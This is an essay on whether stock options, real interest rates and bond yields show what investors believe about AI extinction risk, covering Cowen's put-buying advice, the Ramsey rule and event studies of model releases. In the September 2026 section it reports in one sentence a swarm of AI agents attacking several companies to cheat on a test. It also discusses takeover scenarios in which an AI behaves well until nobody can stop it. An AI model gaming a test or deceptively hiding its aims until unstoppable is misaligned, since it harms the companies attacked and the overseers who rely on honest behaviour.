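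The puts are more attractive than they look in the table, for two reasons. Their price would jump as soon as traders began to fear a crash, so she could sell them at a profit before the index had fallen all the way. AI could also cause a crash that humanity survives and after which money keeps its value. If she thinks the chance of that is 3% a year, she breaks even without counting extinction.

But her puts pay only if the index falls fast. If it fell by 20% a year for three years, it would lose almost half its value and none of her puts would pay, because each new one would have a strike price 30% below an already lower index.

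### Why many pessimists own shares

Cowen gave his August advice in reply to the writer Tom Chivers, who had called the demand a misunderstanding. Chivers expects AI to boost the economy enormously, so he thinks shorting shares would be a terrible idea. He also sees a real risk that AI will kill everyone, in which case shorting would be pointless.

The columnist Yglesias (2026) developed the same thought in September in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*. People who worry about AI safety believe that AI will transform the world and might then wipe out humanity. The first belief matters far more to an investor. Such people have mostly advised him to buy stocks, starting with Nvidia, and some recommend options that pay if the whole market rises rapidly. He argues that, for an investor, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble.

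Shapira (2026), who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and gives human extinction a 50% chance by about 2050, forecasts an "Icarus curve", in which AI will be the best thing that ever happened to the economy right up until it stops obeying people.

These are good reasons not to sell shares short. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and has to buy them back later, so her losses have no limit if the price keeps rising. If she shorted the index at 1,000 and it doubled, she would be down $1,000 per unit, and if it then fell by half, she would only be back where she started. Investors who doubt AI for ordinary commercial reasons have the same fear. In Mint's *Skeptical investors are hunting for ways to short the AI frenzy*, one strategist said he didn't have the nerve to short a share that might leap on a single positive headline. A hedge-fund manager who had shorted Nvidia gave up after a small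 loss, although he still expected its sales to slow.

Cowen's version avoids most of this, because the pessimist keeps her shares and can lose no more on the puts than the premium. Buying new puts every year also lets her raise the strike price as the index rises. Once the index has doubled to 2,000, her new put has a strike price of 1,400 and pays $400 if the index then falls 50% to 1,000. If the price of a put doubles too, $7,500 buys half as many, and the crash still pays her $150,000. A boom therefore makes Cowen's advice fail only if it lasts until the world ends. Shapira more or less claims that it would, but Chivers and Yglesias don't.

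*Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* reaches a similar conclusion by modelling an investor who divides her money between a bond, an AI share and another share. Believing that doom is likely gives her no reason to hold fewer shares. It makes her value the distant future less, but it doesn't change which assets offer the best return for their risk. However, the model assumes that each share's average return and riskiness stay the same over time, so it leaves out a boom followed by a crash, which is what Cowen's puts are for.

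Cowen has the stronger argument about Nvidia. As Strange Loop Canon also points out, someone who bought Nvidia shares bet that AI would become powerful, not that it would become deadly. Optimists about AI bought them too, so the profits don't show which group is right. Yglesias finds it "a little embarrassing" that the safety view is so hard to distinguish from optimism in this respect, though he also blames optimists for calling everyone with safety concerns a "doomer" and then wondering why they don't act as if they were doomed.

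Shapira returned to the subject in the autumn of 2026, in an episode of his podcast with the author Robert Wright. In reply to Cowen, he valued the US stock market from a pessimist's point of view at about 20 times the coming year's earnings, which he said was also its actual price. If that is right, a pessimist has no reason to think shares are too expensive. Shapira seems less comfortable about interest rates, which he lists under the heading "Where Cowen Has Me".

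### An end that nobody sees coming

If AI took over without any visible trouble first, the puts would be useless. One of Cowen's critics on X held that AI systems would control all infrastructure before any human began to worry about a takeover. Cowen replied in *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) that the critic was already a human worrying about one. He finds it odd to foresee the danger yet expect nobody else to notice as cyberattacks and other problems multiplied, though he admits the position isn't strictly self-contradictory.

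Cowen also points out that a pessimist who buys puts out of her savings and then dies suddenly has not given up anything she would have enjoyed. That is true if she would otherwise have left the money in savings. But if the world survives and ten years pass without a crash, she will have spent $75,000 on puts and will have less to live on.

His more interesting argument is that events before the end would persuade more people of the danger, and that those people would then sell shares. A pessimist can reject the claim that events would persuade more people without claiming special foresight. If she expects a dangerous AI to behave well until nobody can stop it, her belief in the danger rests on arguments that are already public, and she has no reason to expect new evidence that would persuade people who have rejected them.

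Their rejection should still make her less confident. If thousands of intelligent people have heard the same arguments and remain unconvinced, she has to explain why they are wrong. But if she lowered her credence from 50% to 20%, she would still be a pessimist, and she would have even less reason to buy the puts.

In the essay on Strange Loop Canon, the writer set out to show that Yudkowsky and others were wrong to say that they couldn't bet on their fears. He thought they could at least keep renewing long-dated puts. He ended up agreeing that a person who can't say what will happen or when has very little to bet on, though he also calls the belief in an undetectable catastrophe unfalsifiable. He suggests that a pessimist with a few million dollars could ask a bank to write a special contract, under which she would pay a premium every year and the bank would pay out in an AI disaster. The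 contract would be expensive, and she would collect only if the bank survived the disaster.

### The cost of waiting

Many pessimists expect some warning but don't know when it would come. According to Cowen, the podcaster Rob Wiblin raised this problem and that of choosing which shares to bet against. Cowen answered that if the choice of shares matters so much, the danger can't be very systemic. A put on a whole index would cover a general collapse. Pessimists who are unsure of the timing can buy a new option whenever the old one expires, so they don't need one that lasts ten years.

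She can, but the premiums add up. In the example, she would pay $150,000 over twenty years without a crash, as much as one crash would pay her. A pessimist who shares Shapira's date of 2050 might have to wait even longer. Starting now makes good sense if she thinks the serious danger is two years away, but little if she thinks it is fifteen.

Cowen also suggested in 2024 betting on volatility, which means betting that share prices will swing more widely in either direction. This doesn't require predicting a fall, but the funds usually used for it lose value steadily while markets are calm. One well-known fund lost about 90% of its value in five years. Even the panic of early 2020 only brought it back to its 2017 level, so anyone who had bought more than about three years before the panic still lost money.

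The disaster must also be large enough for Cowen's puts to pay off. He suspects that pessimists dismiss something like $100 billion in extra cybersecurity costs because it seems too mundane beside their larger fear. He may be right about their psychology, but a loss of that size would be far too small, at well under 1% of the value of the US stock market. A wave of AI-assisted hacking could even raise some share prices. Shares of the security company CrowdStrike more than doubled in the six months to September 2026, partly because investors expected its customers to need more protection.

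### What nobody will insure

The CrowdStrike figure comes from Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*, an Economist column of September 2026 that takes Cowen's challenge seriously but mostly sides with the pessimists. It agrees with Cowen that successful trades would make the pessimists' predictions more credible well before the final disaster. It also suggests that a worried investor could buy credit-default swaps, contracts that pay if a borrower fails to repay, on the debt of regional banks, which may be especially vulnerable to hacking and fraud.

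The column's main argument is that the more extreme dangers have no price. People normally buy insurance against floods, fires and terrorism, but insurers have been reluctant to cover AI. Earlier in 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released a template that excludes damage caused by generative AI from a wide range of claims. Several large insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude such risks. A few start-ups want to offer cover, but they are tiny compared with the possible losses. Insurers can price a risk when they have records of how often it has happened, and they have almost none for AI.

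An insurance policy against extinction itself would fail for the same reason as a plain bet on extinction, which is that nobody would be left to collect the payout.

This is right about extinction, but Cowen proposed insuring against the crash that might come before it, when exchanges and brokers would still be working. Puts also avoid the problem that has scared off the insurers, because the seller of an index put doesn't have to define an AI disaster or estimate how likely one is. He only has to price a fall in the index, whatever causes it, and he has a century of share prices to help him. The insurers' retreat is a better argument against the claim that investors have considered the danger of AI and found it small, since insurers who refuse to quote a price don't necessarily think the risk is low.

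### Whether markets fell before past disasters

Cowen's advice works only if share prices fall while there is still time to spend the winnings. The results of a few rough historical tests are mixed.

The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914 led to the First World War within five weeks. The historian Niall Ferguson, who studied European government bonds of the period, found little sign that investors expected a general war until the last days of July, after Austria-Hungary had sent Serbia its ultimatum on 23 July. The London and New York stock exchanges closed on 31 July, and New York did not resume trading in shares until December. The owner of a put would have had about a week to sell it at a profit, and then could not have sold it on the exchange for more than four months. The example above left out the risk that the market would be closed when the owner wanted to sell.

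In October 1962 the American government knew about the Soviet missiles in Cuba for six days before President Kennedy announced their discovery on the evening of the 22nd. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by a little under 3% the next day and made up the loss the day after. This was the closest the world has come to nuclear war, yet the fall was far too small for Cowen's puts to pay off. War could have followed within days of the announcement, so a put owner would have had very little time to benefit even if prices had collapsed.

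The 2020 pandemic is the best evidence for Cowen's view. China locked down the city of Wuhan on 23 January, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency a week later. Yet the S&P 500 closed at a record high on 19 February. It then fell 34% to its lowest close on 23 March. Fewer than 1,000 Americans had died of the disease by then, out of an eventual total of more than a million. Investors reacted slowly to public evidence, but before most of the harm, and anyone who had bought protection in January had plenty of time to spend the proceeds.

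She would also have needed good timing. At the March low, a put with a strike price 30% below the February record would have paid $40 for every $1,000 of the index, or $30,000 on her $7,500. The index was back at a record by August, so a put held until it expired at the end of the year would have paid nothing.

In all three cases, prices moved days or weeks before the worst. That is enough warning for a disaster as slow as a pandemic but not for one as fast as a nuclear exchange, and people who fear AI disagree about which it would resemble. Most people also survive a pandemic or a world war, so none of these cases shows how prices would behave before an event that killed everyone.

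### How investors reacted to AI warnings in 2026

In February 2026 the firm Citrini Research published a "thought experiment" in which AI pushes unemployment above 10% by 2028, people stop spending and a financial crisis follows. The Irish Times' *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) reports that the post briefly shook Wall Street and hit software shares, which had already fallen a long way. Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* also names it as one catalyst of the sell-off. The post contained no new evidence, and Cowen thought very little of it rested on sound macroeconomics. Still, the sell-off supports his view that fear of AI can lower share prices before anything terrible has happened. But this fear was about jobs and profits, and investors could expect to live through any losses from holding the wrong shares.

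The warnings in September were about extinction. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* describes how Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and said that it and its rival OpenAI were racing to build technology that could destroy humanity. Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings for years, but his story reached national television. A swarm of AI agents had recently attacked several companies to try to cheat on a test, which may have made people more receptive. Barack Obama urged Democrats to focus on the danger, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down.

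Investors were mostly unconcerned by the warnings. An analyst at the ratings agency S&P said that the end of civilisation doesn't come up in his meetings (Peck, 2026, *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*). Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the warnings might even help AI companies, since businesses and governments would have to buy more AI to defend themselves against it. Others worried that the warnings would prompt the White House to take a stake in Anthropic. Michael Burry, the investor famous for predicting the American housing crash, called the companies' push for a slowdown "self-serving" because it would hold back competitors and make the technology sound more valuable, according to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*.

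This is awkward for Cowen's 2024 argument that if markets would not fall in advance, the pessimists must be predicting that their ideas would never spread. In September 2026 their ideas spread quickly to politicians and the heads of the largest AI companies, yet the investors Peck interviewed were still unmoved. The second step of his argument, from persuasion to selling, looks weaker than the first. Someone who comes to believe that everyone may die has no obvious reason to sell shares, since cash would be no more use to her than shares if that happened. It is still early, though, and investors also ignored the pandemic for four weeks.

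AI shares fell sharply later in the autumn. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) attributes the steep drop in November to a leadership crisis at Nvidia, large Democratic gains in the midterm elections, and worries about circular financing, in which AI companies fund each other's purchases. On 1 December Nvidia's shares were still about 34% below their October record. A put bought at that record, with a strike price 30% below it, would have been worth something. The S&P 500 was still up about 8% for the year, so the index puts in the example would have expired worthless.

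A pessimist with Nvidia puts could therefore have made a profit that autumn for reasons unrelated to extinction. In *The Chips Are Down*, a talk about an earlier slump in technology shares, Krugman warns against reading much into stock market events. A crash would also be weak evidence that extinction is coming, because a crash is fairly likely anyway if AI shares are overpriced.

Rising demand for protection is a weak warning sign for the same reason. Hindustan Times' *AI Investors Are Racing to Get Insurance on the Biggest Market Bet* reports strong demand in 2026 for puts and credit-default swaps on AI companies. The buyers include former technology employees whose wealth is tied up in a single company's shares. Some of the most popular contracts were puts on CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. They would pay if its shares fell from about $55 to below $35 by 2028. These investors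 are doing roughly what Cowen recommends, but they are insuring against AI earning too little to repay what companies have spent on it. Many of them don't think that is likely. Dave Olsen, the president of Jump Trading, compared it to insuring a house that he doesn't expect to catch fire.

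## What real interest rates say about extinction

A thirty-year government bond is also a bet on survival. The buyer lends money now and benefits later only if somebody is there to repay her and she is there to spend the money. If savers in general doubted this, they would spend more and lend less, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning in an argument about AI in January 2023.

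People who expect AI to make everyone rich also have a reason to save less, because they expect to have plenty later and need the money more now. Fear of extinction and hope of a boom should therefore both raise long-term real interest rates. But rates were low in 2021 and 2022. The real rate on thirty-year US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and had averaged 0.7% over the year. In autumn 2021 Britain sold fifty-year bonds at a real rate of minus 2.4%, so the buyers agreed to get back about 30% of the purchasing power they lent.

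Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors thought AI was unlikely to transform the world within thirty to fifty years, for good or ill, and other people should take that seriously, or investors were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could make a lot of money.

### Deriving the rate

Suppose a saver is deciding whether to lend one more dollar for a year at a real interest rate r. She will get back 1 + r dollars, but a dollar next year is worth less to her than a dollar today for three reasons.

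She is impatient, so she multiplies the value of anything that comes a year later by 1 / (1 + ρ). She also may not be alive then, because humanity has a chance h, called the hazard rate, of dying out during the year. And if her spending grows at a rate g, she will be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to her. This multiplies the value of next year's dollar by 1 / (1 + g)^γ, where γ is the number that described the 60-year-old saver's caution. Here γ measures how much people dislike having plenty in one year and little in another.

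She is indifferent about lending the dollar when what she gives up equals what she expects to get:

1 = (1 + r) · (1 − h) / [(1 + ρ) · (1 + g)^γ].

If the market rate is higher than this, savers like her will lend more and push it down. If it is lower, they will lend less and push it up. When the numbers are small, the equation simplifies to

r ≈ ρ + h + γ · g,

or impatience, plus the hazard rate, plus growth multiplied by the aversion to uneven spending. Economists call this the Ramsey rule, after the same Frank Ramsey who measured belief by betting. They usually count the hazard rate as part of impatience, but it helps to keep the two apart here.

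With impatience of 1%, growth of 2%, a γ of 1 and no risk of extinction, the real rate is about 3%. A 20% chance of extinction over ten years is a hazard rate of 2.2% a year, since 0.978 to the tenth power is about 0.8. That raises the real rate by about 2.2 percentage points, to 5.2%. The exact equation gives 5.3%, as in the table.

| Chance of extinction within ten years | Hazard rate per year | Real interest rate | Growth that would give the same rate with no risk of extinction |
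|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 20% | 2.2% | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 10.4% | 9.3% |
| 90% | 20.6% | 29.7% | 28.4% |

The hazard rate raises the interest rate only because money is worthless after extinction. A survivable catastrophe has the opposite effect, because people save to protect themselves against being poor. If γ is 1 and a disaster would halve everyone's spending, a dollar repaid afterwards would be worth twice as much as usual. A 2.2% yearly chance of such a disaster would lower the rate by about 2.2 percentage points, if the bonds still paid. The two effects would cancel for a saver who thought AI was equally likely to kill everyone and to halve their spending, so that saver would accept the same interest rate as one who expected neither.

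### What forecasts of AI would imply

Chow and colleagues applied a fuller version of this equation to Ajeya Cotra's published forecast of when transformative AI might arrive. In simplified form, her forecast gave it a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, then 3% a year until 2036 and 4% a year until 2052. Chow and colleagues assumed that its arrival would bring a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance that economic growth would jump from 1.8% to 30% a year.

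With these assumptions, the model predicted a thirty-year real rate of 5.9%. With no chance of transformative AI, it predicted 2.8%, which was already above the 1.6% that bonds paid. The gap of about three points between the predictions is therefore more informative than their levels, and it depends mostly on how soon people expect the technology.

| Chance of transformative AI | Points added to the thirty-year real rate |
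|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's forecast) | 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 |

No real rate in Chow and colleagues' data had ever gone above 5%. Judging by the last two rows, most savers in 2023 probably didn't expect transformative AI within ten years. The top rows are harder to rule out. Thirty-year real rates rose by two points during 2022 alone, which they attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks. An extra half point due to AI could easily have gone unnoticed in that rise.

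The model also predicts nearly the same interest rates for extinction as for a boom. Raising the chance that transformative AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% moves the thirty-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. After fifteen years of 30% growth, people would be about fifty times as rich, and with a γ of 1 an extra dollar would be worth a fiftieth as much to them. For someone pricing a bond, that is almost the same as the dollar being worth nothing, as it would be after extinction.

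### Testing the formula

The formula rests on assumptions about how people save, so it needs checking against real interest rates. These are hard to measure because most bonds pay a fixed sum of money, and researchers have to guess what inflation the lenders expected. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the academic version of the argument, mostly uses inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. British data on these bonds go back to 1985, Canadian data to 1991, Australian to 1995 and American to 1999.

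To cover more countries, they also took the yields on ordinary ten-year bonds and subtracted professional forecasters' expected inflation over the same period, using surveys that cover 89 countries. For both kinds of bond, they also subtracted an allowance for the risk of government default, based on the price of insuring against it.

They then compared ten-year real rates with forecasters' growth expectations, first in levels and then in changes between surveys. Another test used the value of new patents, which can raise growth expectations for reasons largely unrelated to interest rates. In every test, higher expected growth went with higher real rates. The size of the effect is uncertain, but in the 2023 post's simple linear fit, each extra percentage point on the ten-year real rate went with about one extra point of yearly growth over the following decade. Chow and colleagues warned against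 taking that fit too seriously. The ten-year periods overlap, and rates and growth both move slowly, so a long chart contains far fewer independent observations than it seems to.

This evidence concerns growth. Nobody has a record of how extinction risk has changed over time, so we can't check whether interest rates followed it. Chow and colleagues looked instead at people whose own life expectancy changed. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their expected lives, and people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These cases support the idea that people invest less in a future they may not see, though someone who expects only their own early death is in a different position from someone who expects everyone to die.

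In theory, real interest rates are tied more firmly to extinction risk than to economic growth. Growth raises rates only if it makes an extra dollar less valuable. It might not if people care mainly about keeping up with their neighbours, who would be getting richer too, or if AI created new things worth saving for, such as a treatment that added decades of healthy life. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". None of these exceptions applies to extinction, and in every standard model that Chow and colleagues review, a higher risk of death raises the real rate. But there is almost no direct evidence for this link, which is the one that matters most to a pessimist.

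### Who could correct a mistaken rate

In ordinary markets, a few well-informed people can correct a wrong price. Chow and colleagues note that after the government announced the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, the shares of lithium producers rose by 461%, although nobody had said publicly that the bomb used lithium. If investors can work out a military secret, they should also be able to notice that the world may be about to change. Chow and colleagues estimated that if long-term rates were wrong by three percentage points, investors could make about $1 trillion in US government bonds alone.

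People who guessed right about lithium could spend their profits, but someone who bets correctly on extinction may not be able to. Suppose a trader has conclusive evidence that the world will end in 2036, while long-term real rates are 2%. She can short government bonds, which makes money if interest rates rise because bond prices then fall. But rates will rise only if many other people start to save less, and her evidence won't change their behavior while she keeps it to herself. If they find out on the last day, she will have no time to spend her profit. Selling her position in 2035 wouldn't solve this, because the buyer would have the same problem and less time.

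She can gain without anyone else's help by borrowing and spending, but this barely affects the interest rate. The world saves about $30 trillion a year. If a million pessimists each saved $20,000 a year less, the total would fall by $20 billion, or less than 0.1%. There is also a limit to how much more even a billionaire can enjoy spending.

A small group of people who are right therefore cannot move a long-term interest rate much. Chow and colleagues themselves describe asset prices as roughly an average of investors' views, weighted by wealth. If people with 1% of the world's wealth gave extinction a 50% chance within ten years and everyone else thought it impossible, the average hazard rate would be about 0.07% a year, which is too small to detect in bond prices.

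Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They answered that the trader makes money if other investors change their minds, whether or not the world later ends. They argued that someone who refuses the bet must believe both that AI will take over almost overnight and that financial markets react very slowly. They also mentioned that Paul Christiano, who had disagreed with Yudkowsky about how abruptly AI would advance, had himself written about shorting thirty-year US government bonds.

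They are right that shorting bonds can pay, and it has an advantage over Cowen's puts. A short seller pays the interest on the bonds but earns interest on the cash from the sale, so waiting costs her much less than buying new puts every year. She can still lose a lot of money. Suppose she shorts $10,000 of an inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment in twenty years, at a real rate of 1.6%. She gains about $4,400 if the rate rises by three points, but loses about $8,200 if it falls by three points. Since long-term rates move by a point or two for reasons unrelated to AI, a sensible pessimist would risk only a small part of her wealth.

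Small positions don't correct prices in a market as large as the one for US government bonds. Private investors held about $17 trillion of these bonds in early 2023, so a fund that shorted $1 billion would have traded less than 0.01% of the total. A commenter on the post said that nobody at Jane Street, a large trading firm, bets the firm's money on interest rates over several years. A trader there who wanted to make this bet would have to leave and persuade someone to give her hundreds of millions of dollars.

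Because a correction may come late, she also has to predict when ordinary savers will become frightened enough to spend their savings, and whether that will leave her time to enjoy the profit. A low rate may mean that investors think extinction is unlikely, but it may equally mean that they don't expect other people to be frightened soon. The warnings of September 2026 left most investors unmoved, which suggests that this expectation would be reasonable.

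Chow and colleagues also argued that borrowing pays off even if the market never corrects itself. As in a prepaid bet, the pessimist gets the money now and repays it only if the world survives, and she could spend it on AI safety if she had no use for it herself. This is sound advice, subject to the limits on credit that Colbourn ran into, but it doesn't answer the objection, because she can borrow for years at a rate she thinks is too low without raising it.

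Another commenter doubted that traders had any view on the matter for prices to reflect. He thought that trading firms' internal messages would contain no estimates of when transformative AI would arrive, and that "Market prices aren't mystical". Someone replied that if the idea is true, traders are missing a profit whether they have rejected it or never considered it. That is a good reply about most things traders might overlook, and a fairly good one about a boom, because profits would still be worth something afterwards. It fails for extinction, because nobody would be alive to spend most of the profits.

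The part of the 2023 argument that survives is its finding that the savers who held most of the world's wealth were not behaving as if they expected either extinction or enormous riches within ten years. The price of a thirty-year bond is hard to reconcile with a pessimist's claim that everyone secretly knows the end is near, but it is consistent with the claim that most people haven't noticed.

### How bonds react to new AI models

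If bond investors paid no attention to transformative AI, yields (the interest rates that bonds pay at their current prices) shouldn't change when a company releases a new model. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests this on 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024. The models came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, and included GPT-4 and several versions of Claude and Gemini.

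They compared US government bond yields fifteen trading days before and after each release. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average. To see whether this could be luck, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times, each time using the same number of randomly chosen dates. For bonds of ten years or longer, only 2% or 3% of these random sets produced an average change as large.

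When AI models were released, yields moved by ordinary amounts but tended to move in the same direction. The researchers had expected that if investors learned something important about AI from the releases, yields would move unusually far, up or down depending on whether each model was better or worse than people had hoped.

According to the Ramsey rule, a fall in yields means that investors expect slower growth or think extinction less likely. Andrews and Farboodi add another possible outcome, "bliss", in which AI produces so much that money stops mattering. Bliss and extinction have the same effect on a bond, because its payments are worthless in both. If the whole fall came from these two outcomes, the average release lowered the combined annual chance investors assign to them by about 0.13 percentage points compared with ordinary days, or nearly 2 points over 15 releases.

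This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 argument. A yearly chance can fall by 2 percentage points only if it started at 2% or more, or rose in the meantime, and 2% a year amounts to 45% over thirty years. Chow and colleagues thought real interest rates in 2022 were too low to be consistent with a chance that large. Both readings can be true only if investors became much more hopeful or fearful on days without a model release, then less so after each release.

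*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), an expanded version last revised in July 2026, covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields again fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The pattern didn't depend on any two or three releases, and it differed from what happened around central bank meetings, technology conferences and government bond auctions.

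This time Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by whether they seemed to show faster or slower progress. They used the forecasting site Metaculus, where people predict when the first general AI system will arrive. If the median prediction moved earlier around a release, they counted the release as good news about AI progress, and if it moved later, as bad news. Yields fell mostly around the good news. So investors apparently accepted lower interest rates when AI seemed to be coming sooner, the reverse of what the 2023 argument predicts.

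A believer in the formula could explain this by saying that investors saw each new model work well and decided that catastrophe was less likely, or that AI would be useful without making the economy grow explosively. But other theories fit at least as well. In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the economist Caleb Maresca models an economy in which people have different assets and AI can do most human work. Growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe bonds falls almost to zero. As Andrews and Farboodi explain it, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds expect to have less to spend, so they save more and rates fall even during a boom.

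Andrews and Farboodi also raise the possibility that the gains from AI will go to rich households, which save a large part of their income, or that AI will improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Björkegren, who built on their work, found that yields fell around releases of models that companies keep on their own computers but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. The rise might mean that investors expect freely available models to spread wealth more widely, or that they think such models are more dangerous because nobody can take them back. The formula predicts higher rates in both cases.

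### Why rates rose anyway

Real interest rates have risen since 2020, which could be taken as a sign that investors fear extinction. The asset manager State Street, in an analysis with data up to 2025, suggested that if the rise was only temporary, real yields offered buyers of long-term bonds their best opportunity in nearly twenty years. In the United States, many estimates of the natural rate, the short-term real rate expected once temporary disturbances have passed, have risen by about one percentage point. If AI extinction risk accounted for that entire increase, the implied risk would be 1% a year, or about 10% over ten years.

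In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) looked for the days when the natural rate rose. They used four daily estimates of the rate, all derived from the prices of inflation-linked bonds, and added up the changes in three-day periods around different kinds of news. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around AI releases. News about government spending and borrowing accounted for about a fifth of the overall rise, and they think this share is probably an overestimate because they counted many events as fiscal news.

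Christensen and Rudebusch also tested whether long-term rates have risen since 2020 because of the meetings at which the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets interest rates. Earlier research had found that almost all of the decline in long-term rates before the pandemic happened in the days around these meetings. They found that those days account for none of the rise since 2020, which they call a puzzle.

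Their result makes the 10% figure look very doubtful but doesn't rule it out. Investors also learn about AI on many days when no company releases a model, and their worry may grow over months of reading rather than in response to any particular event. But if fear of extinction did raise rates, the effect didn't show up on the dates when people had most reason to think about AI.

Other researchers have looked for investors' beliefs in what technology companies spend. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, argue from this spending and from the industry's own forecasts that people expect rapid growth, with great uncertainty about how much. Halperin was still discussing why such expectations hadn't reached interest rates in an interview of March 2026, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).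 The uncertainty could be part of the reason. If growth varies at random from year to year, the Ramsey rule needs another term,

r ≈ ρ + h + γ · g − ½ · γ² · (variance of growth).

With a γ of 2 and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the new term lowers the real interest rate by 2 percentage points, which is nearly enough to offset the effect of a 20% chance of extinction within ten years.

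### The same rate from different fears

The next table shows three invented economies where savers hold very different beliefs but bonds pay the same interest rate. All three have a γ of 1, and the figures are in percentage points.

| Part of the real rate | No effect from AI | Uneven AI boom | 20% chance of extinction in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatience | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Growth | 2 | 4 | 2 |
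| Hazard rate | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Heavy government borrowing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Saving as a precaution | −1.5 | −3.5 | −3.7 |
| Real interest rate | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An observer sees only the bottom row. To calculate the hazard rate, he has to estimate the other rows and subtract them, so an error of one percentage point in any of them produces an equal error in the hazard rate. An error of that size is the difference between no risk and a 10% chance of extinction within ten years. Economists don't know the natural rate to within a percentage point even when they leave extinction out.

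Some other influences on real rates are large but change slowly. Government borrowing pushes rates up, while people saving for long retirements push them down. Rates on ordinary bonds also include compensation for the risk that prices will rise faster than lenders expect. Inflation-linked bonds mostly avoid this problem, but lenders may want extra interest because the bonds are harder to sell quickly or because rates could change while their money is tied up.

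Central banks matter most over short periods. When a central bank raises its interest rate to fight inflation, real rates rise for a while and growth slows, whereas the formula links high real rates to fast growth over the long run. Officials also disagree about how to respond to AI. Christensen and Rudebusch report that Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, has raised his estimate of the long-run real rate, partly because he expects AI to make businesses want to invest more. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, thinks AI will hold prices down, which would let the bank keep rates lower. So an announcement about AI could move bond yields just by changing what traders expect the central bank to do.

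Comparing two assets can remove some of the ambiguity. Andrews and Farboodi point out that extinction makes every payment due after it equally worthless. Suppose a safe payment due in 2040 costs $80 today, and a risky payment due on the same date costs $60. If investors come to believe there is a 10% chance of extinction before 2040, and their other beliefs stay the same, the prices fall to $72 and $54, so the risky payment still costs three quarters as much as the safe one. If the ratio changes, the cause must be something other than the chance of extinction, such as a new view of how well companies will do.

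Andrews and Farboodi's 2025 version contains a rough test of this kind. Yields on company and government bonds both fell around AI releases, and they found no significant change in the gap between them. That is what one would expect if investors had come to think extinction less likely, but also if they had come to expect slower growth with no change in the risk that companies would fail. A change in the expected chance of bliss would also leave the gap unchanged, since neither bond's payments would be worth anything to people who already had everything they wanted.

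## What share prices and prediction markets leave out

Extinction would make shares, bonds and prediction-market contracts all worthless, so traders gain nothing by favouring one over another because of that risk. Some people conclude that calm markets are no evidence against extinction. Others reply that market prices also seem to imply tiny odds of disasters just short of extinction, which should reassure a pessimist at least a little.

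### Hanson's odds of a very large loss

Hanson made the reassuring argument in *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*. He took his formula from Pindyck and Wang's *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes* (2009), which uses share prices to infer the disasters investors seem to expect. Sudden losses make share returns lopsided and produce more extreme months than ordinary ups and downs would. Pindyck and Wang measured these features in US data from 1947 to 2008 and used them to estimate the frequency and size of shocks that destroy part of the country's capital, including its skills and know-how.

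They found a shock every 1.4 years on average, with a typical loss of about 4%. The chance that at least one shock in T years destroys a fraction L of capital or more is

1 − exp[−0.734 · T · (1 − L)^α],

where α sets how quickly larger losses become rarer. With their estimate for α of 23.17, there is a 57% chance of losing 15% or more in a single shock at some point in fifty years.

Hanson applied the formula to two centuries and much larger losses. He then repeated the calculation with an α of 6.27, which makes huge losses far more likely. Other economists had estimated that value from past falls in consumption. The table adds a 95% figure to his first set of results, and a last column that is explained below.

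| Loss from a single shock within 200 years | α from share prices | α from past falls in consumption | The same α, with the frequency of past falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 1.6 in 100,000 | 85% | 17% |
| 80% or more | 1 in 100 trillion | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 95% or more | 1 in 10^28 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |

Hanson's gloomier figures are too pessimistic. Pindyck and Wang point out that the 6.27 comes only from falls of 10% or more, but Hanson combined it with the frequency of shocks of every size. Together, the two numbers imply a loss of at least 10% every two or three years. Pindyck and Wang cite a historical count that found about one every 26 years, and the last column uses that rate.

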